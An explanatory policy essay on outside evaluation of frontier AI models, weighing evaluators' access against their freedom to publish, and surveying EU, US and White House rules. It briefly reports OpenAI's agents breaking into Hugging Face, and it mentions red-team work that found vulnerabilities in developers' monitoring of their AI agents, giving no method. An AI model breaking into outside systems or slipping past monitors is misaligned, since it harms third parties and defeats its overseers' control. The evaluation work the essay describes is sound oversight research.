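Suppose Larch, the invented model, has 20 serious problems, and its maker offers the institute a choice of two deals. Under the first, the institute can read internal documents and interview staff, but the company must approve anything it publishes. The institute finds 16 of the problems, and the company approves publication of only four. Under the second, the institute can publish whatever it likes but gets only an ordinary test account for two weeks. It finds eight problems and publishes them all. The public therefore learns of twice as many problems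 under the second deal, even though the institute finds half as many.

| Deal | Problems found | Share published | Problems the public hears about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep access, company approves the report | 16 | 25% | 4 |
| Ordinary access, free publication | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| Very little access, free publication | 3 | 100% | 3 |
| Deep access, narrow redactions | 14 | 79% | 11 |

In the third row, the company reacts to free publication by giving almost no access, which leaves the public worse off than under the first deal. Developers' defenders warn about this outcome, but the public would be worse off only if the institute lost more than three quarters of its findings. The fourth row is roughly what METR hoped for from Anthropic in October.

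The table doesn't account for whether the company fixes the problems. If it fixed all 16 after hearing about them privately, most people would be better off with the first deal, even though they would never hear about 12 of the problems. If it fixed only the problems that became public, they would be better off with the second. The choice therefore depends on how much access developers actually withdraw and whether they act on what evaluators tell them.

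### What happened after unwelcome reports

METR plainly thought it could lose access by publishing. It let the companies in its pilot leave silently, and it left out some unflattering claims partly to stay on good terms with them. These choices are only weak evidence that the companies would have withdrawn access. METR had no template to work from and may have asked for less than it could have got.

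The pilot also suggests that access and freedom to publish can grow together. METR thanked the four companies for more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than it had received in earlier work. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that this access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed.

Developers have kept working with METR after embarrassing reports. According to METR's *Updates*, a staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March 2026. In May METR criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic still let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and in October it gave METR employee-like access without a veto. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees,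 working with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI made METR an embedded assessor less than a month later.

These months were unusual, though, because OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face and the heads of both companies had publicly promised independent evaluation. Turning METR away would have looked terrible. METR also describes itself as tactful, and developers might treat a blunter evaluator worse. METR's November reports are a harder test because they contradicted Anthropic's reassuring account of its research speed. A month later there was no public sign that Anthropic had cut METR's access, but the terms METR gets next year will be more informative.

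There seems to be no clear public case of a frontier developer cutting off an evaluator because of a published report. Anthropic's decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI comes closest, but no public evidence links it to AISI's publications. If anything, the case suggests that discretion doesn't guarantee access, since AISI publishes much less about unreleased models than METR does. Anthropic also halted METR's check of how the company divided its compute, but before METR had reached a conclusion.

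The lack of cases of developers withdrawing access is only mildly reassuring. A developer can punish an evaluator by giving it three days with the next model instead of three weeks, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason not to complain.

Social media companies have been less patient with outsiders. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site and had found ads without the required labels. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, but an official at the commission publicly rejected that explanation. In 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, closed CrowdTangle, a tool journalists had used to see which posts were spreading. Meta did take part in METR's pilot, so it can cooperate with outsiders when it wants something from them.

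### Why developers want outside reports

Developers mostly want credibility. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote that outside assessments may help to confirm safety claims or build confidence in them "in appropriate contexts". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says such evaluations play a critical role in strengthening safety. Such statements are easy to make, but the companies have also spent staff time on outside testing. Anthropic is working with METR, Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

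An outside report reassures customers and investors only if they believe it could have been negative. If a company can block unfavorable findings, the favorable ones it allows are less convincing. The evaluator's freedom to publish is therefore part of what makes its report useful to the company, which gives evaluators more bargaining power than METR's caution implies.

Credible outside evaluators are also scarce. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations helped with evaluations at different developers, and some were funded by the developers they helped. A developer that fell out with METR would struggle to find an equally credible replacement. But a developer that only wants to be able to mention an outside evaluator can choose one that asks for fewer publication rights. Evaluators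 could make this harder by agreeing on minimum publication terms and refusing work that doesn't meet them. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter is a first step towards this.

### Whether companies act on findings

The best evidence on repairs comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of the 211 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

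The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179, or 86%. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding. They found that governments responded slightly more often, with some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

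Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings recorded as having no response. A developer that quietly retrained its model after reading a report counts as not having responded, and companies have legal and commercial reasons not to publicize such a fix. The study also can't show what happens to findings that evaluators never publish, because it began with published reports.

Even so, this makes deep access without publication less attractive. The argument for it assumes that the company fixes the problems evaluators report. Outsiders can't confirm this for most published findings, and they have even less reason to assume it for unpublished ones.

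The study also suggests that critical reports seldom force developers to do anything expensive in public. If so, publication disciplines companies less than some people expect, but companies also have less reason to punish evaluators for publishing. The Belfer researchers recommend formal mechanisms for company responses and follow-up, which an access agreement could easily include. For example, the company behind Larch could have 30 days to state what it had changed, and the institute would publish the reply. The company wouldn't have to reveal how it trains its models.

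### Europe's compulsory access

A law can make it expensive for developers to refuse access, but legislators still have to decide what the public sees. The European Union has gone furthest on access. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

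The European Commission can demand documents and fine a company that sends incomplete or misleading ones, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. If the documents aren't enough, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, the Commission's *Article 92* allows its AI Office to test the model. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do so.

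The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives testers better terms than any METR has announced. Testers may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the testers are doing.

The Act does much less for publication than for access. Article 92 doesn't require anyone to publish the results of an evaluation. Article 78 requires everyone involved in enforcing the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and appointed experts also have a duty of professional secrecy. A METR researcher who tested Larch for the Commission might see more than METR sees inside Anthropic but be allowed to publish nothing. The Commission must also consider any contracts an expert has had with developers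 over at least the previous 12 months, which could count against the evaluators who know the models best.

When a company claims that information is secret, the Commission rules on the claim first, and the company can challenge the ruling in the EU's courts. The regulation requires officials to weigh the need to disclose each document against the harm, but only when they decide what an accused company may see of the case against it, not what the public may see.

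A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Signatories send full safety reports on their models to the AI Office. They also publish a summary, without sensitive commercial information, if that is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. They should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code doesn't define the word. Under the code, evaluators would control the publication of their own findings, but only within their existing duties of confidentiality, which in practice are set by the access agreement.

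Enforcement of the EU AI Act has barely started. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and more than 30 companies received them (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases, but the Commission wouldn't comment on which versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of any model so far.

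### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on developers' disclosures about themselves. A large developer has to publish its safety framework and, when it releases a new frontier model, a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cyber security, public safety or national security. But it has to describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years.

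SB 53 legally requires a redaction notice, but the developer writes it, and nobody independent has to read the missing text and judge whether it matters. If the state attorney general thinks a redaction is unjustified, they can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million, and a court would decide. The law doesn't override access agreements or give evaluators a right to publish, so it probably doesn't cover the cuts Anthropic made to METR's report on research speed.

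Developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from using models internally. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version has similar rules on publication and redaction. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which may ask harder questions than an emergency service would because it is used to supervising banks. Like California's law, the act doesn't give outside evaluators a right to publish. Congress could override both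 laws, as President Trump has urged.

Several bills in Congress would go further on access. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Developers that refused would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. On 24 September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill for a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Both bills, and the AI Incident Reporting Act, will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first.

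Without a special rule on publication, the Trade Secrets Act would make officials at either department cautious about what they released. Congress would have solved the problem of access, but the public would learn little more than it does now.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

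The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the six companies then accepted. By 31 December, each will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

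The roadmap is the only item on the list that a company has to announce. The auditor doesn't have to publish anything or finish its work by a set date. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm that reports only to the company's managers. Anthropic and OpenAI already have agreements with evaluators that publish, so the terms the other four companies offer will be more revealing.

| Law or agreement | Who receives the evidence? | Who publishes? | Who settles a dispute over secrecy? |
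|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission and its appointed experts | Nobody has to publish an evaluation | The Commission, then EU courts |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services, for incidents and internal risks | The developer; the state publishes anonymised summaries | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Mainly the developer | A court, if the attorney general sues |
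| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy | The department, within existing disclosure law | Courts, under the same law |
| White House accord | The auditor and the company | The developer announces a roadmap | Nobody |

### Whether compulsion backfires

Critics of compulsory access argue that it would make developers defensive. An engineer who now tells METR about a strange result over lunch would instead wait for a written question and answer through a lawyer. The company would provide only what the law required and fight any further requests in court.

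Europe's experience with social media supports them. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing that access. X then challenged the fine in court. A frontier model would be obsolete long before such a case ended. AI developers will have similar opportunities for delay, because they get at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The European Commission's *Article 101* also lets the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

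A developer can also keep its model out of a market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, complaining that European regulation was too unpredictable. This is a much more expensive way to avoid an evaluator than declining a voluntary test. A company is unlikely to give up hundreds of millions of customers to hide one bad score, but it might delay a model's European release by a few months.

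Experience in industries where submission has been compulsory for decades suggests that the damage is manageable. Drug companies kept applying to sell medicines in Europe after losing their lawsuits over disclosure, and American banks still took the stress tests after suing the Federal Reserve. Companies in both industries submit because they can't do business otherwise, so the regulator can publish a critical finding without risking future access.

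Aviation has a good system for publishing candid findings. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records after a crash, and it publishes what it finds. It lets the manufacturer help with the investigation, because the manufacturer knows the aircraft best, but the board controls what is released. In 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after a Boeing executive discussed an open investigation with reporters. The law also lets the board disclose trade secrets to protect health and safety, normally after giving the owner a chance to comment.

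NASA has also run a confidential reporting scheme since 1976. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers describe their own mistakes, NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for accidental violations that they report promptly. So the threat of compulsion hasn't stopped people from volunteering information.

Legislators writing AI law could copy both halves. The law would give the institute a right to Larch's test results, incident logs and unreleased versions, and let it publish its conclusions after Larch had commented. Employees could report their doubts separately under a promise that nobody would publish their names or use the reports to punish them. The institute would have to work faster than the transportation board, however, whose major investigations usually take a year or more. It would need a deadline short enough for it to publish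 while the model is still in use.
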